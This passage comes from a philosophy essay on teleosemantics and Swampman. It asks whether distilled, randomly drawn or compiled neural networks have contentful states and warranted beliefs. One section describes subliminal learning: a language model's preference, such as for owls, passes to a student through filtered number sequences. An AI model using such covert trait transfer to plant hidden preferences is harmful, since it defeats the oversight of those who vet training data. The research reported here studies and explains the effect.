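Papineau's formula gives the state a content once we specify the end it serves. The most immediate end is matching the teacher, which succeeds if the teacher would answer "crow". But the engineer wanted to identify birds and chose this teacher because it is good at that, so matching the teacher is also a means to that end. As with the frog's signal, teleosemanticists disagree about which of these ends determines the content. Papineau prefers the most immediate effect, which seems to make the state about the teacher's outputs, while Millikan's approach seems to make it about the birds.

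On a third answer, a state has the function of tracking whatever training retained it for tracking. The teacher learned from correct labels, so its loss went up each time it called a rook a crow. Its state therefore has the function of tracking crows, and it misrepresents rooks. The student learned from the teacher's answers, so calling a rook a crow brought its loss down. Its state has the function of tracking crows or rooks, so it is correct in both cases. When both models call a rook a crow, only the teacher is mistaken, although a birdwatcher who relied on either would write down the wrong species.

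If a biology teacher confused the two birds, we would say that the pupil had a false belief about rooks, not a true belief about the teacher. But the pupil meant to learn about birds, and can go outside and look at them. A distilled network has no such intention, so the comparison supports the second reading only if the engineer's purpose can substitute for the pupil's intention.

### How closely students match

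Student models often give different answers from their teachers. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) describes experiments in which students had the same architecture as their teachers, so a perfect match was possible. With a small network and handwritten digits, student and teacher gave the same answer on more than 99 per cent of test images. With a deeper network and photographs of a hundred kinds of object, their answers matched on only about 77 per cent. On the images used for distillation, longer training raised agreement only from 79 per cent after 300 passes through the data to 83 per cent after 5,000.

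Some students were also more accurate than their teachers, which is possible only if the two don't match perfectly. If a student's states are about its teacher's outputs, these improvements are errors, even though they make the student better at the task. Later work suggests that imperfect matches are normal. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) again found that students with their teacher's architecture never agreed with it completely. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak correlation in language models between how well a student performs and how closely it agrees with its teacher.

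Stanton and colleagues got an almost perfect match by starting the student near the teacher's final weights. They blended those weights with random ones:

starting weights = λ × teacher's final weights + (1 − λ) × random weights

The student matched the teacher poorly when λ was 0.25 or less, but agreement was close to 100 per cent when λ was 0.375 or more. When λ is 1, the student starts with the teacher's weights, so distillation has nothing to correct and the process is just copying. Copying and distilling are therefore two ends of a continuous range. Someone who thinks that copies inherit functions and students don't has to say where in the range inheritance stops, or accept that it comes in degrees.

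In another test, the student started from the weights the teacher had before training. This made the two models' internal activity slightly more alike but did not affect how often they agreed. Sharing initial weights can matter a great deal, however, when the outputs the student learns from have no obvious connection with what it acquires.

### Preferences passed on through numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment. A language model told to love owls produced sequences of numbers. The experimenters filtered out anything that referred to owls, then fine-tuned (trained a little further) a second copy of the model on the numbers. The second copy came to prefer owls too. The effect largely depended on the teacher and student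 starting as the same model.

Cloud and colleagues also produced subliminal learning in a small digit-recognition network. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) uses the same design, in which the network has ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher trains on images of digits, with no loss applied to its extra outputs. A student with the same starting weights then trains to match only the teacher's extra outputs on 60,000 images of random noise. In the original experiment, a student trained this way got more than half of the test digits right, compared with about a tenth for guessing, although it had never received an image of a digit, a label or the teacher's digit outputs.

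A tiny network shows how this can happen. Suppose it takes an input x and produces a main output, 2ax, and an extra output, ax, where a is the only weight that can change. The teacher and student both start with a = 1. The teacher learns to make its main output 3x, which requires a = 1.5, so its extra output becomes 1.5x. To match that extra output, the student must also move a to 1.5, which makes its main output 3x too. Another student might start with different weights, so that its extra output is −ax while its main output is still 2ax. It can match the teacher's extra output only with a = −1.5, which makes its main output −3x.

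*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result for an idealised case in which the two networks share their starting weights and the teacher has taken one training step on one example. When the student takes a small step towards the teacher's extra outputs, its answer about the digit also changes, and to a first approximation this change cannot make the answer worse.

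This student is a difficult case for accounts based only on its own training. None of its weights changed because they helped it to recognise digits, so on these accounts its ability to do so would seem to have no function. Millikan's condition for copies handles this case better. If the teacher had learned to recognise letters instead, its extra outputs would have been different, and so would the student's weights. The student's internal states therefore depend on the teacher's in something like the way a copy depends on an original, unlike those of the network that learned to draw the skull.

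The owl preference is different, because the student seems to have learned nothing about owls from the teacher's numbers. Blank and colleagues explain such preferences by a steering vector, a list of numbers that pushes a model's answers in some direction when added to its internal activity. They found that telling the teacher to love an animal has nearly the same effect as adding one such vector, and that fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers gives the student a similar vector. Adding the student's vector to the original model made it express the preference far more often, without any fine-tuning. For rabbits and frogs, the corresponding vector did not change the original model's favourite animal, and students didn't acquire those preferences either. If some state in the student is about owls, it was already in the model that teacher and student came from, and anyone giving a historical account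 should look for its content in that model's training on text.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a student on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, and included the model's standard opening instructions in the training. When the test also included those instructions, up to 50 per cent of the student's answers mentioned wolves, compared with 9 per cent before fine-tuning. When the test omitted them, at most 13 per cent did. The effect also disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of a small add-on called a LoRA adapter.

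Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find subliminal learning with all the weights free to change. They also found a much weaker effect between models with different starting weights, which Blank and colleagues had thought was ruled out. Using Pythia, a family of small language models, Tang and colleagues counted the runs in which a student preferred the chosen animal more strongly than every student in a control group did. When the teacher and student came from the same model, this happened in 97 per cent of runs, and the median increase in the animal's probability in those runs was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data, it happened in 19 per cent of runs, with a median increase of 0.8 points. Shared starting weights therefore help a lot when a student learns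 from numbers, but they aren't necessary. When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each next word, sharing a model gave no consistent advantage.

### Korean that the outputs don't reveal

A student's starting weights can also give it capabilities that its outputs don't show. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one language model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and another with the same architecture on only the same English text. They then used the English model to teach two students, one starting with the bilingual model's weights and the other with random weights. They trained both students to match the teacher on English and Korean text until the difference was close to zero, so both did as badly on Korean as a model that had never learned any.

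Then they trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps. The student that had started out bilingual learned it quickly. The student that had started with random weights learned much more slowly, at about the same speed as the teacher. The researchers found the same pattern with models that had learned multiplication and division and were then trained to match a teacher that could only add and subtract.

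They turned this into a way of removing dangerous abilities. An engineer first suppresses the ability with an ordinary unlearning method, then distils the resulting model into a student with random weights, which learns the model's remaining abilities but little of the suppressed one. Training a new student from scratch takes a lot of computing, so they also tried partly damaging the suppressed model's weights, by shrinking them and mixing in random noise, and then repairing the model by distillation. More damage made the ability harder to recover but took more computing to repair. In a test on Google's Gemma 2 2B, the method made hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security harder to recover, but lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge by nearly five points.

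The student that started out bilingual seems to have still known some Korean, although nothing in its outputs showed it. This conflicts with Hinton and colleagues' view of knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, since the two students' mappings were almost the same. It fits a history-free account that considers internal structure, because the two students had different weights.

### History as a cause and history as a constituent

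What a network knows depends on its history in the sense that its history causes it to have the weights it has. On a historical account of content, history is also part of what gives a state its content, so two networks with the same weights can differ in what their states are about. None of these experiments tests that further claim, because they all compared networks with different weights.

Suppose a network that began with random weights and never trained on Korean ended up, by chance, with exactly the weights of Lee and colleagues' formerly bilingual student. If it then trained on the same Korean text with the same settings, it would learn as quickly as the student did, because the result of each step depends only on the current weights, the data and the settings. A duplicate of the owl-loving student would also name owls as often as the student does, even if it had never trained on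 numbers. Any test that consists of running a network, training it further or examining its internal activity must give the same result for a model and its duplicate. Historical accounts don't predict that duplicates will behave differently, so these matching results aren't evidence against them.

A network's history can still be useful evidence about its weights. Nobody can tell everything a model could quickly relearn by inspecting its billions of weights, so an auditor who learns that a student started out bilingual has a good reason to test it for Korean. Doctors ask about childhood illnesses for a similar reason, because they indicate which antibodies a patient is likely to have now. Such records can be wrong, however. Tang and colleagues had to train new models after discovering that some published ones had the same starting weights when they were supposed to have different ones.

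To find a case where the further claim makes a difference, we need a student that exactly duplicates its teacher. The teacher can be the surveyor's network, which multiplies a flat's floor area in tens of square metres by 3 to estimate its rent in hundreds of pounds. Suppose a student has a single weight that starts at 0, and it trains to match the teacher's outputs on arbitrary numbers. Its weight also approaches 3, and after enough steps the computer stores the same bits for both. The letting agency now uses both networks to estimate the rent of a 70-square-metre flat that will rent for only £1,900. Both output 21, which the agency reads as £2,100. On a history-free account based on present use, both have made the same mistake about the rent. On a historical account that ties a student's states to its teacher's outputs, only the teacher has made a mistake, and the student is right because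 21 matches the teacher's output.

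## Accidental devices and networks nobody trained

In 1997 the philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson imagined an accidental device that somebody comes to depend on. Papineau tells a simplified version in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman* (2001). Surgeons of the future use silicon implants to treat patients who can no longer form certain beliefs. Stray molecules in the laboratory form a perfect replica of an implant, and a surgeon installs it by mistake. The patient recovers just as she would have with the original. If she later learned where the device had come from, it would be absurd for her to complain that it had no history of selection.

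Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson argued that we care about what our beliefs respond to and what they lead us to do, not about their past. If a belief's content depended on selection, the patient would not have regained what she had lost, yet she would have no reason to mind.

An implant made on purpose would not raise this problem because, as Papineau notes, it would have a selection history of a sort, through the beliefs and desires of the technician who made it. An accidental implant has no such technician, but the rest of the patient's brain still evolved to guide her behaviour, and it responds to the implant's states. In Papineau's basic formula, content depends on the end that the consumer serves, and here the consumer is the rest of the brain. Taken literally, the formula gives the implant's states content as soon as the surgeon connects it, just as it made the forester's network represent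 rents in the letting agency. Swampman has no older part that could act as the consumer, so he is a harder case for the theory than the implant.

Dretske used an accidental device to support the opposite conclusion. According to *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, he imagined a whirlwind that assembles a duplicate of his Toyota, and expected people to agree that the needle on its fuel gauge doesn't represent how much fuel is in the tank. That may seem right while nobody is using the car, but a driver who had relied on the gauge for a month to decide when to stop for petrol would say it was wrong if the needle stuck at "full" and the car ran dry. Our intuitions about accidental devices seem to depend at least as much on how people use the devices as on where they came from.

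### Killing swamp people

Teleosemanticists used to reply that a good theory can overrule intuitions about such strange cases. Papineau gave this reply until a graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, asked him about eating swamp people. If they have no thoughts, killing them for meat would seem to be all right, but Papineau agreed that it would clearly be wrong.

Papineau first answered that swamp people might be conscious even if their states had no content, and that this would be reason enough not to kill them. Sundt-Ohlsen pointed out that most people think cows are conscious but still eat them. On the usual view, killing a person is much worse than killing a cow because people make plans, form relationships and take on projects. All of these require states that are about something, which swamp people would lack according to teleosemantics.

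Papineau then changed his reply. In everyday thinking, we identify a belief by its role, meaning its typical causes and effects. Teleosemantics is a theory about which states fill this role in the actual world, and it holds that they are states with a history of selection. In actual creatures, the states that fill the role also have the history, so we never need to choose between the two. But our moral concerns depend on the role, so if we imagine a creature whose states have only the role, we still care about it.

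He supports this with the usual comparison with water. A traveller dying of thirst in an alien desert would be foolish to refuse a pool of drinkable XYZ because it isn't H2O. This is no objection to the theory that water is H2O, because the theory doesn't imply that only water can quench thirst.

On this view, a teleosemanticist doesn't even have to deny that Swampman has beliefs. If the word "belief" always refers to the kind of state that fills the role in our world, Swampman has none. If it refers to whatever fills the role in the situation we are considering, he has plenty. Papineau regards this as a question about how English speakers use a word, and thinks his theory is true either way. (By 2022, he had adopted the stricter view that selection is the essence of representation.)

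The reply protects teleosemantics by weakening its claim. If the theory only identifies what fills the belief role in actual creatures, it doesn't show that a duplicate lacks beliefs or knowledge. Defenders of history-free accounts could accept the theory in that form, so Papineau needs the stricter view to disagree with them about duplicates.

Evidence could, however, refute the 2001 version, and Papineau admits that real cases would be a serious threat. A theory can dismiss a few exceptions for the sake of simplicity, as he thinks chemists might do with rare molecules of heavy water. But if there were many actual swamp people, states with a history of selection would not fill the belief role, and teleosemantics would be false.

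### The first creature of its kind

In *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, Peters (2014) argues that there have been many such creatures. At one time, no animal had states that represented anything. Suppose a chance mutation then gave one animal, C1, an internal state that occurs when a certain danger is near and makes C1 avoid it. C1 therefore lives longer and has many offspring that inherit the state.

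In the offspring, the state has a history of selection, though only one generation long. According to standard teleosemantics, the state therefore represents the danger in the offspring's case but not in C1's, even though C1 avoids the same danger in the same way. Unlike Swampman, C1 has ancestors and isn't a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of the creatures it is compared with. But Peters thinks these differences don't matter, because the new state plays the same role in parent and offspring, and none of C1's ancestors had it.

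One might object that evolution is too gradual for this, since no animal acquires the ability to represent things in a single generation. Peters replies that even a series of tiny changes must include a first representational state, though it may differ only slightly from the one before it. He adds that C1 is not an isolated exception, because every kind of representation that evolved must have had a first owner.

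His reply to gradualism also makes the conclusion easier to accept. If the first representational state was barely representational, teleosemantics implies only that C1 lacked something its offspring barely had. There may not have been a definite first case, just as there is no definite day on which a child becomes tall.

These creatures may also not be plentiful in the way that matters. A new belief doesn't need its own history of selection if it comes from a mechanism that was selected for forming beliefs, as Millikan's example of the chameleon's new shade of brown shows. So only the first owner of each new mechanism is an exception, though it may have billions of descendants that are not. Heavy water is also plentiful in absolute terms, since roughly one water molecule in 3,000 contains an atom of heavy hydrogen, but nobody thinks this refutes the theory that water is H2O. C1 could be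 a similar exception.

Peters mentions another argument, from Graham Macdonald. If C1's state represented nothing, selection can't have favoured it for representing the danger, and selection only makes more copies of a trait, so it is unclear how representation ever arose. A teleosemanticist can answer that selection favoured the state because it made animals avoid the danger. The first heart to pump blood didn't yet have the function of pumping it, but selection could still favour hearts that pumped. This answer is consistent, but it makes content depend on having the right ancestors, which is what the critics object to.

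Peters's main target is a group of theories on which conscious experience consists of representing things in a certain way. If teleosemantics is also true, the first conscious animals had unconscious parents that behaved the same way, so consciousness seems to make no difference to behaviour. Michael Tye, who defends such a theory, suggested in 1998 that a creature without a design could still represent whatever its states track when it is functioning well in its surroundings. Peters objects that C1 might waste energy running away from a harmless, slithering animal. If those animals then caught a disease deadly to C1, running away would start to help it. By Tye's rule, C1's state would then acquire content, and perhaps become conscious, though nothing inside C1 had changed. That is hard to believe about consciousness but less odd for content, which may depend on a creature's surroundings,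 as Putnam's Twin Earth suggests.

### The odds against an exact match

Real Swampman cases seem more likely to arise in artificial networks than in nature, because a computer can generate random weights quickly. But to duplicate a trained network exactly, the random weights would have to match the trained ones in every bit.

Suppose a network has a billion weights, each stored in 16 bits. A computer that draws every bit at random has an even chance of matching each one, so the probability of matching the whole network is:

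(1/2)^(16 × 1,000,000,000) = 2^(−16,000,000,000) ≈ 10^(−4,800,000,000)

This is one chance in a number with about 4.8 billion zeros. Printing that number at 3,000 digits per page would take 1.6 million pages.

A network that works equally well is far more likely than an exact match, because a vast number of different weight settings compute nearly the same thing. Engineers often store weights in 8 bits instead of 16 with little loss of performance, which suggests that about half the bits hardly matter. If the computer has to match only the other 8 billion bits, the probability rises to about 10^(−2,400,000,000). The order of the units doesn't matter either, as long as each unit keeps its own connections. A single layer of 4,096 units has about 10^13,000 possible orders, all of which give the same outputs. If nothing in the network uses the outputs of certain units, the weights leading into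 those units can have any values.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated how likely random weights are to behave much like the trained version of Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights. They moved away from the trained weights in random directions and measured how far they could go before the model's predictions changed noticeably. From these distances, they estimated that a random draw from the distribution used to start Pythia's training would have about a one in 10^360,000,000 chance of landing in this region. They compare this to correctly guessing one particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row.

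This figure can't be compared directly with the billion-weight calculation, because it comes from a much smaller model and a different way of drawing the weights. It is also probably too low, because the method tends to miss the directions in which the region extends furthest and ignores equivalent networks elsewhere, such as those with the same units in a different order. The estimate depends heavily on how closely two networks' predictions must match to count as equivalent. For Pythia, the probability grew roughly as if each weight multiplied it by the square root of the permitted difference in predictions. By that rule, permitting a hundred times as much difference would remove about 31 million of the 360 million zeros.

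Something that filled the belief role without a history of selection would count against Papineau's theory, even if it didn't duplicate anything. Nobody will find a language model by drawing weights at random, but researchers have come closer with simpler networks.

### Drawing until something works

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tested a method they called guess-and-check. A computer draws all of a network's weights at random, tests the network on the training examples, and draws new weights if the network gets any of them wrong. With few training examples, networks found this way did about as well on new images as networks trained by gradient descent.

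The tasks had to be tiny. According to slides for the paper, one test required a network to distinguish two kinds of handwritten digit after fitting only 16 images. If each answer were a coin toss, about one network in 65,536 would get all 16 right. With 100 images, it would be about one in 10^30. Random networks' answers aren't really coin tosses, but the number of networks that must be tried still rises very quickly with the number of examples.

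Such a network does surprisingly well on images it was never tested on. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) think this is because the usual architectures make simple functions much more common than complicated ones, and a simple function that fits the training images will probably fit similar images too. They got similar results with a different loss, but not with an architecture they had designed to remove the preference for simple functions. Scherlis and Belrose's estimates are consistent with this explanation. When they trained an image classifier to fit its training data but do badly on some held-out pictures, the region of equivalent weights around it was smaller than for a normal network.

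Whether guess-and-check would also work for large networks is uncertain. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, note that earlier experiments seem to contradict one another, and that in some of them the random networks that fitted the training data did poorly on new data. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) calls the question open for wide and deep networks. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a result in favour of the method. Suppose a small network of width w and depth d could explain the data, and someone draws at random from all the larger networks, of width W and depth D, that fit the training examples. The number of examples needed for the drawn network to do well on new data then grows roughly as:

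w × d × W × D

If the small network has 5 layers of 10 units and the large one has 20 layers of 1,000 units, this is 1 million, although the large network has about 19 million weights. The formula omits constants and some slowly growing factors. The reason is that the small network fits inside the large one in enormously many ways, so networks that behave like it greatly outnumber those that fit the examples by luck. But Madhow and Wang acknowledge that nobody could carry out such a draw.

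In guess-and-check, the computer selects a network by keeping it because it classified the training images correctly, and discards the others. On a historical account that counts being kept for an effect as a basis for function, the surviving network has the function of telling the two digits apart. It is less clear what functions, if any, the network's parts have on that account, because the computer never tested them separately.

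Between the draw and the check, however, the network briefly has no such history. Its weights are the same before and after it passes the check, so on this account passing can give its states content without changing them. This repeats Peters's argument with exact duplicates, and every successful run of guess-and-check produces such a case. But a network that distinguishes two digits hardly fills the belief role, so Papineau could accept the example without giving up his theory.

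*Teleosemantics and Swampman* describes a Swampwoman who looks just like Millikan but whose brain fits the world so badly that she copes poorly with everything around her. We would hardly credit her with a huge number of false beliefs about cats and water. If an accident scrambled Millikan's own brain into the same state, though, we might well say that she now had many such beliefs. The paper concludes from this contrast that history matters to content. Similarly, a randomly drawn network that fails the check by answering "3" to every image doesn't seem to have mistaken views about digits, while a trained network damaged until it did the same might seem to be making mistakes. But we may describe the damaged network this way just because we know what it used to do, or because of what we still want it to do. If so, the description doesn't show that the network's present states are about digits.

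### Choosing from random weights

Other researchers have found capable networks inside much larger random ones. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) started with a network whose weights were random and never changed them. They gave each connection a score, adjusted the scores by gradient descent, and used only the highest-scoring connections in each layer. An unused connection's score went up if the connection would have pushed the next unit in a direction that reduced the loss, so it could eventually replace one in use.

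They tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in many categories. A random network with 69 million weights classified 73.3 per cent of the test photographs correctly when they kept 30 per cent of its connections. An ordinary trained network about the size of the part they kept did equally well. Training all the weights of the full network gave 78.1 per cent. In the best random network, all the weights in a layer had the same size, and only their signs, positive or negative, were random.

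Later work extended the idea. *Slot Machines* (2021) describes an image classifier in which an algorithm chose each connection's value from eight fixed random ones. The network did better than a conventionally trained one with the same architecture. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, found translation networks inside a single random layer, which they reused several times with different connections chosen each time. Two of these networks, using word encodings from an earlier trained model, reached 98 and 92 per cent of trained models' scores on standard translation tests.

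Ramanujan and colleagues rightly call such networks untrained, in the sense that no weight changed. But gradient descent searched for a subset of connections that recognises photographs, among about 10^18,000,000 ways to choose 30 per cent of the 69 million. The researchers also proved that, under certain conditions, the loss on the current batch falls whenever one connection replaces another. Each connection swapped in this way is therefore in use because of what it does, which is what a historical function requires, so these networks are not counterexamples to Papineau. The process resembles natural selection more than ordinary training does, because many variants arise by chance and the algorithm only selects among them.

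A critic might point instead to the good subnetworks that nobody has chosen. Ramanujan and colleagues give an informal argument that a wide enough random network almost certainly contains some. If each subnetwork has a probability q of being good enough and there are S of them, the chance that none is good enough is:

(1 − q)^S

If q is one in a billion and S is 10 billion, this is about 0.00005, and S grows very quickly as the network gets wider. So each of the many large random networks that exist may contain a part that could recognise photographs or translate German.

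But such a subnetwork doesn't do anything while the rest of the network is switched on. Ramanujan and colleagues found that the output became random when they kept nearly all the connections. A random network contains a capable subnetwork only in the sense that a block of marble contains a statue. The subnetwork doesn't fill the belief role, because nothing responds to its states the way a believer's behaviour responds to a belief.

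### Compiled, merged and generated weights

Some networks get their weights without gradient descent or any other search. In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues presented Tracr, a compiler that translates a program written by a person into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network used in language models. The program might sort a list, for example, or count how often each symbol occurs. Papineau's remark about the technician covers this case, since a compiled network gets its function from its maker, who wrote the program to do a particular job.

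Engineers also make new networks by merging trained ones, most simply by averaging their weights. If two networks estimate rents with weights of 2.9 and 3.1, the average is 3, a weight neither network was trained to have. In 2025 Takuya Akiba and colleagues published a method that tries many recipes for merging language models, keeps those that score best, and varies them again. The merged model inherits its parents' training histories, and the search adds a fairly literal form of selection. If someone averaged two networks without testing the result, it might have some useful ability by luck, but most of its abilities would still derive from its parents.

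Another method uses one network to generate weights for another. Text-to-LoRA, which Rujikorn Charakorn and colleagues described in 2025, takes a plain-language description of a task and produces a small set of additional weights that adapt a language model to it. The task can be one that Text-to-LoRA wasn't trained on. The weights may then be entirely new, but they have functions by Millikan's definition for the same reason that the chameleon's new shade of brown does.

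None of these networks is the kind of case that Papineau said would refute his theory. Chance alone produces only very simple networks, and any more capable network exists because some process kept what worked or somebody designed it.

However, this defence is available only to historical accounts that accept training and design as sources of function. If states get functions only when selection favours copies of them, and Kingsbury is right that much learning isn't selection, then training would give a language model's states no functions. But once the company copied the file because it worked, the copies' states would acquire functions. The original and the copies would then differ in content although every bit was the same. Unlike the lightning in the swamp, this situation is real and very common. The result is also worse than the one about C1, whose offspring weren't exact duplicates.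 A teleosemanticist can avoid it either by accepting that gradient descent gives states functions by retaining what works, or by denying that language models fill the belief role at all. That denial becomes less plausible as companies use the models to gather information and act on it.

### The textbook in space dust

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a looser version of teleosemantics on which something means whatever it has been optimised to reflect. A reader objected that nothing has optimised Swampman's thoughts. Demski replied in *Teleosemantics & Swampman* (2025) by distinguishing two senses of "optimised". A thing is historically optimised if a past process, such as evolution or gradient descent, shaped it towards some end. It is structurally optimised if, whatever its past, we can predict a lot about it by assuming that it serves some end well. For instance, we can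 predict a chess grandmaster's moves by assuming that they are good, and Swampman's behaviour by assuming that his thoughts fit his surroundings.

If meaning requires only the structural kind of optimisation, Swampman's thoughts are about things, and so are the states of the Swamp LLM. But Demski thinks this view has the drawback of also giving meaning to patterns that a historical account can dismiss as accidents. Somewhere in the universe, drifting dust may happen to form an accurate textbook, or atoms of gas may briefly spell out "1+1=2". He presents this as a choice between two reasonable uses of the word "meaning" and doesn't try to settle it.

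Demski considers the reply that the gas doesn't really look optimised, because the best way to predict gas in general is to assume that it moves randomly. He suspects that this reply fails, since assuming a purpose predicts that particular patch of gas very well at that moment. But picking out the patch takes information. Suppose a computer prints random strings of five characters from a set of 100 symbols. There are 10 billion possible strings, so "1+1=2" should appear about once in every 10 billion. Giving its position in the list takes about ten digits, as many as writing the string itself at two digits per character. Once we have located the string this way, assuming that it is optimised for truth predicts nothing more about it, and doesn't help predict the next string.

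The networks found by guess-and-check are different. Chiang and colleagues' computer selected a network for its answers to 16 images, but that network also did well on others. So by assuming that it is good at telling the digits apart, we can predict more than the answers used to select it. Swampman passes the same test, because he goes on finding doors and answering questions after we have picked him out. A whole textbook in dust is harder to exclude, because every page is accurate by assumption, so someone who had read half of it could correctly predict that the rest would be true.

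James Diacoumis, the reader whose comment prompted Demski's post, suggests another way to exclude the dust. He would have content require a producer and a consumer of the kind teleosemantics describes, but neither would need a history. The dust has no producer or consumer, so it has no content of its own, even if a passing astronaut can read it. Swampman has both, so he is not excluded. The requirement also rules out the unused subnetwork inside a random network, and it allows a network that someone has just drawn and connected to a camera and a sorting machine. A structural account then requires us to accept much less than Demski suggests, though it still has to specify who the consumer is and what the consumer is trying to do, which was the difficulty with the unused files of the surveyor and the forester.

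Demski observes that even in the historical sense, Swampman could have thoughts after a short delay, much as on Shea's account. The gas's pattern disappears at once, which leaves no time for this to happen.

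## A fact written into a model, and whether accidental true belief is knowledge

Suppose the history-free accounts are right and Swampman correctly believes that the pool in front of him contains water. To know this, he also needs warrant.

Suppose someone asks a man whether 1,009 is prime. He can't work it out, so he guesses that it is, and for no good reason he becomes certain. He is right, but he doesn't know that 1,009 is prime. He would have been just as certain that 1,007 is prime, although it equals 19 × 53. A theory of warrant has to explain what his belief lacks.

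### Reliability and design

In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), Alvin Goldman contrasted two kinds of theory. On a "current time-slice" theory, whether a belief is justified depends only on what is true of the believer at that moment, such as their other beliefs and experiences. On a historical theory, it depends on how the believer came to hold the belief. Goldman defended a historical theory called reliabilism, which holds, roughly, that a belief is justified if it came from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, such as looking at something in good light rather than guessing. Most philosophers think knowledge takes more than justification, but reliabilists have applied the same idea to warrant, which is whatever makes a true belief knowledge.

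Twenty years later, Goldman gave an example of why the past might matter. Sally read in a newspaper's science section that broccoli is good for her, and has since forgotten where she read it. If she had read it in a tabloid and forgotten the source, her present state could be the same, but her belief would seem much less justified.

Alvin Plantinga thought that reliability wasn't enough for knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proper Functionalism* describes his case of Sam, whose brain lesion gives him mostly false beliefs but also makes him believe that he has a brain lesion. This process can hardly produce a false belief, since it occurs only in people with the lesion, but Sam doesn't seem to know about his lesion any more than the man who guessed knows about 1,009.

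On Plantinga's own view, proper functionalism, a belief has warrant only if it comes from faculties working according to their design plan, in surroundings that suit the plan. The plan must also aim at true beliefs and be good at producing them. The plan could come from an intelligent designer or natural selection. Sam's belief lacks warrant because the lesion is a defect and not part of any such plan. Millikan had proposed a similar account of knowledge in 1984.

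### Swampman against Plantinga

Swampman has neither a designer nor ancestors, so on the usual understanding he has no design plan. Ernest Sosa used him against Plantinga in 1993. Boyce and Moon (*In Defense of Proper Functionalism*, 2016) report that Sosa thought it possible for Swampman to have "warranted beliefs not long after creation if not right away".

Other philosophers invented similar creatures. Laurence BonJour's Frank has a mind that came together by chance, but he gets an education, takes a demanding job and seems to add to human knowledge. Richard Feldman imagined two scientists who build a creature called Igor and carelessly leave out part of his reasoning, so he generalises too hastily. A brain lesion then makes him look for several examples before generalising. Igor now reasons well only because he isn't working as designed, and Feldman saw no reason to think this made his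 beliefs any less warranted.

Goldman used a version of the Swampman objection in 2009. His own theory, reliabilism, is historical, but it requires only a short history. Swampman comes to believe that the pool contains water by looking at it, and looking is a reliable process whatever produced his eyes.

According to *Plantinga, Sosa, and the Swampman*, Plantinga answered that Swampman may not be possible, and that we would ascribe functions to him anyway. The second answer threatens to make the design plan unnecessary, because if a creature can get a plan just by thinking well, good thinking seems to explain the warrant by itself. Boyce and Plantinga later suggested that Swampman's beliefs are true only by luck, like the belief of the woman who looked at the stopped clock. But although Swampman is lucky to have good eyes, his belief that there was water in the pool wasn't true just by luck,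 since he would not have held it if the pool had been dry. The clock, by contrast, would have shown three o'clock at any time of day.

### Billy and Zork

Boyce and Moon instead try to undermine the intuition behind these cases. They trace it to the principle that if one person's belief has warrant, so does the same belief in anyone else who forms it in the same way and in relevantly similar surroundings. Swampman forms his beliefs as we do, so by this principle, if ours have warrant, his should too.

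Boyce and Moon's counterexample starts from research showing that some four-month-old infants can predict where a moving object will reappear from behind a screen. These infants seem to know, without having learned it, that hidden objects go on existing. Billy, the infant in the counterexample, has a birth defect that makes him believe that red objects cease to exist when they pass behind a screen. In one laboratory he happens to be right, because a laser behind the screen destroys every red object that goes there. Boyce and Moon judge that Billy still doesn't know that the object has gone, even though his response is reliable in that laboratory.

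Zork is an alien child from a planet where red spheres often appear and then vanish as soon as somebody stops watching them. His species has an inborn tendency to believe that they have vanished. If human infants know that hidden objects persist, then Zork knows that a hidden red sphere has gone. Aliens then abduct Billy and put him next to Zork. The two children watch the same sphere go behind a screen, the same physical process occurs in both brains, and both believe that the sphere no longer exists. Boyce and Moon conclude that Zork knows this and Billy doesn't, and that the principle is therefore false.

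The example makes a good case that history can affect warrant even when two believers work identically. It doesn't show that Swampman knows nothing, and Boyce and Moon don't claim that it does. Billy's belief comes from a defect, but Swampman has no defects because there is no standard for him to fall short of. Someone who agrees with Sosa could therefore require only that a believer not be malfunctioning. Igor would be a problem for that requirement, since he malfunctions and seems to know more as a result. In *An Explanationist Defense of Proper Functionalism*, Moon and Boyce (2023) revise their theory partly to deal with malfunctions that make a creature more reliable, and accept that some malfunctions are compatible with warrant.

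Part of this reply extends to machines. The forester's network in the letting agency resembles Billy on Zork's planet, so one could say that only the surveyor's network has warrant there. But this verdict has weaker support than the one about the children. Boyce and Moon rely on everyday judgements about infants, which they call "closer to home" than judgements about swamp creatures, and nobody has comparable experience with networks. They also allow that what matters may be the believer's species rather than its design, and a network has no species.

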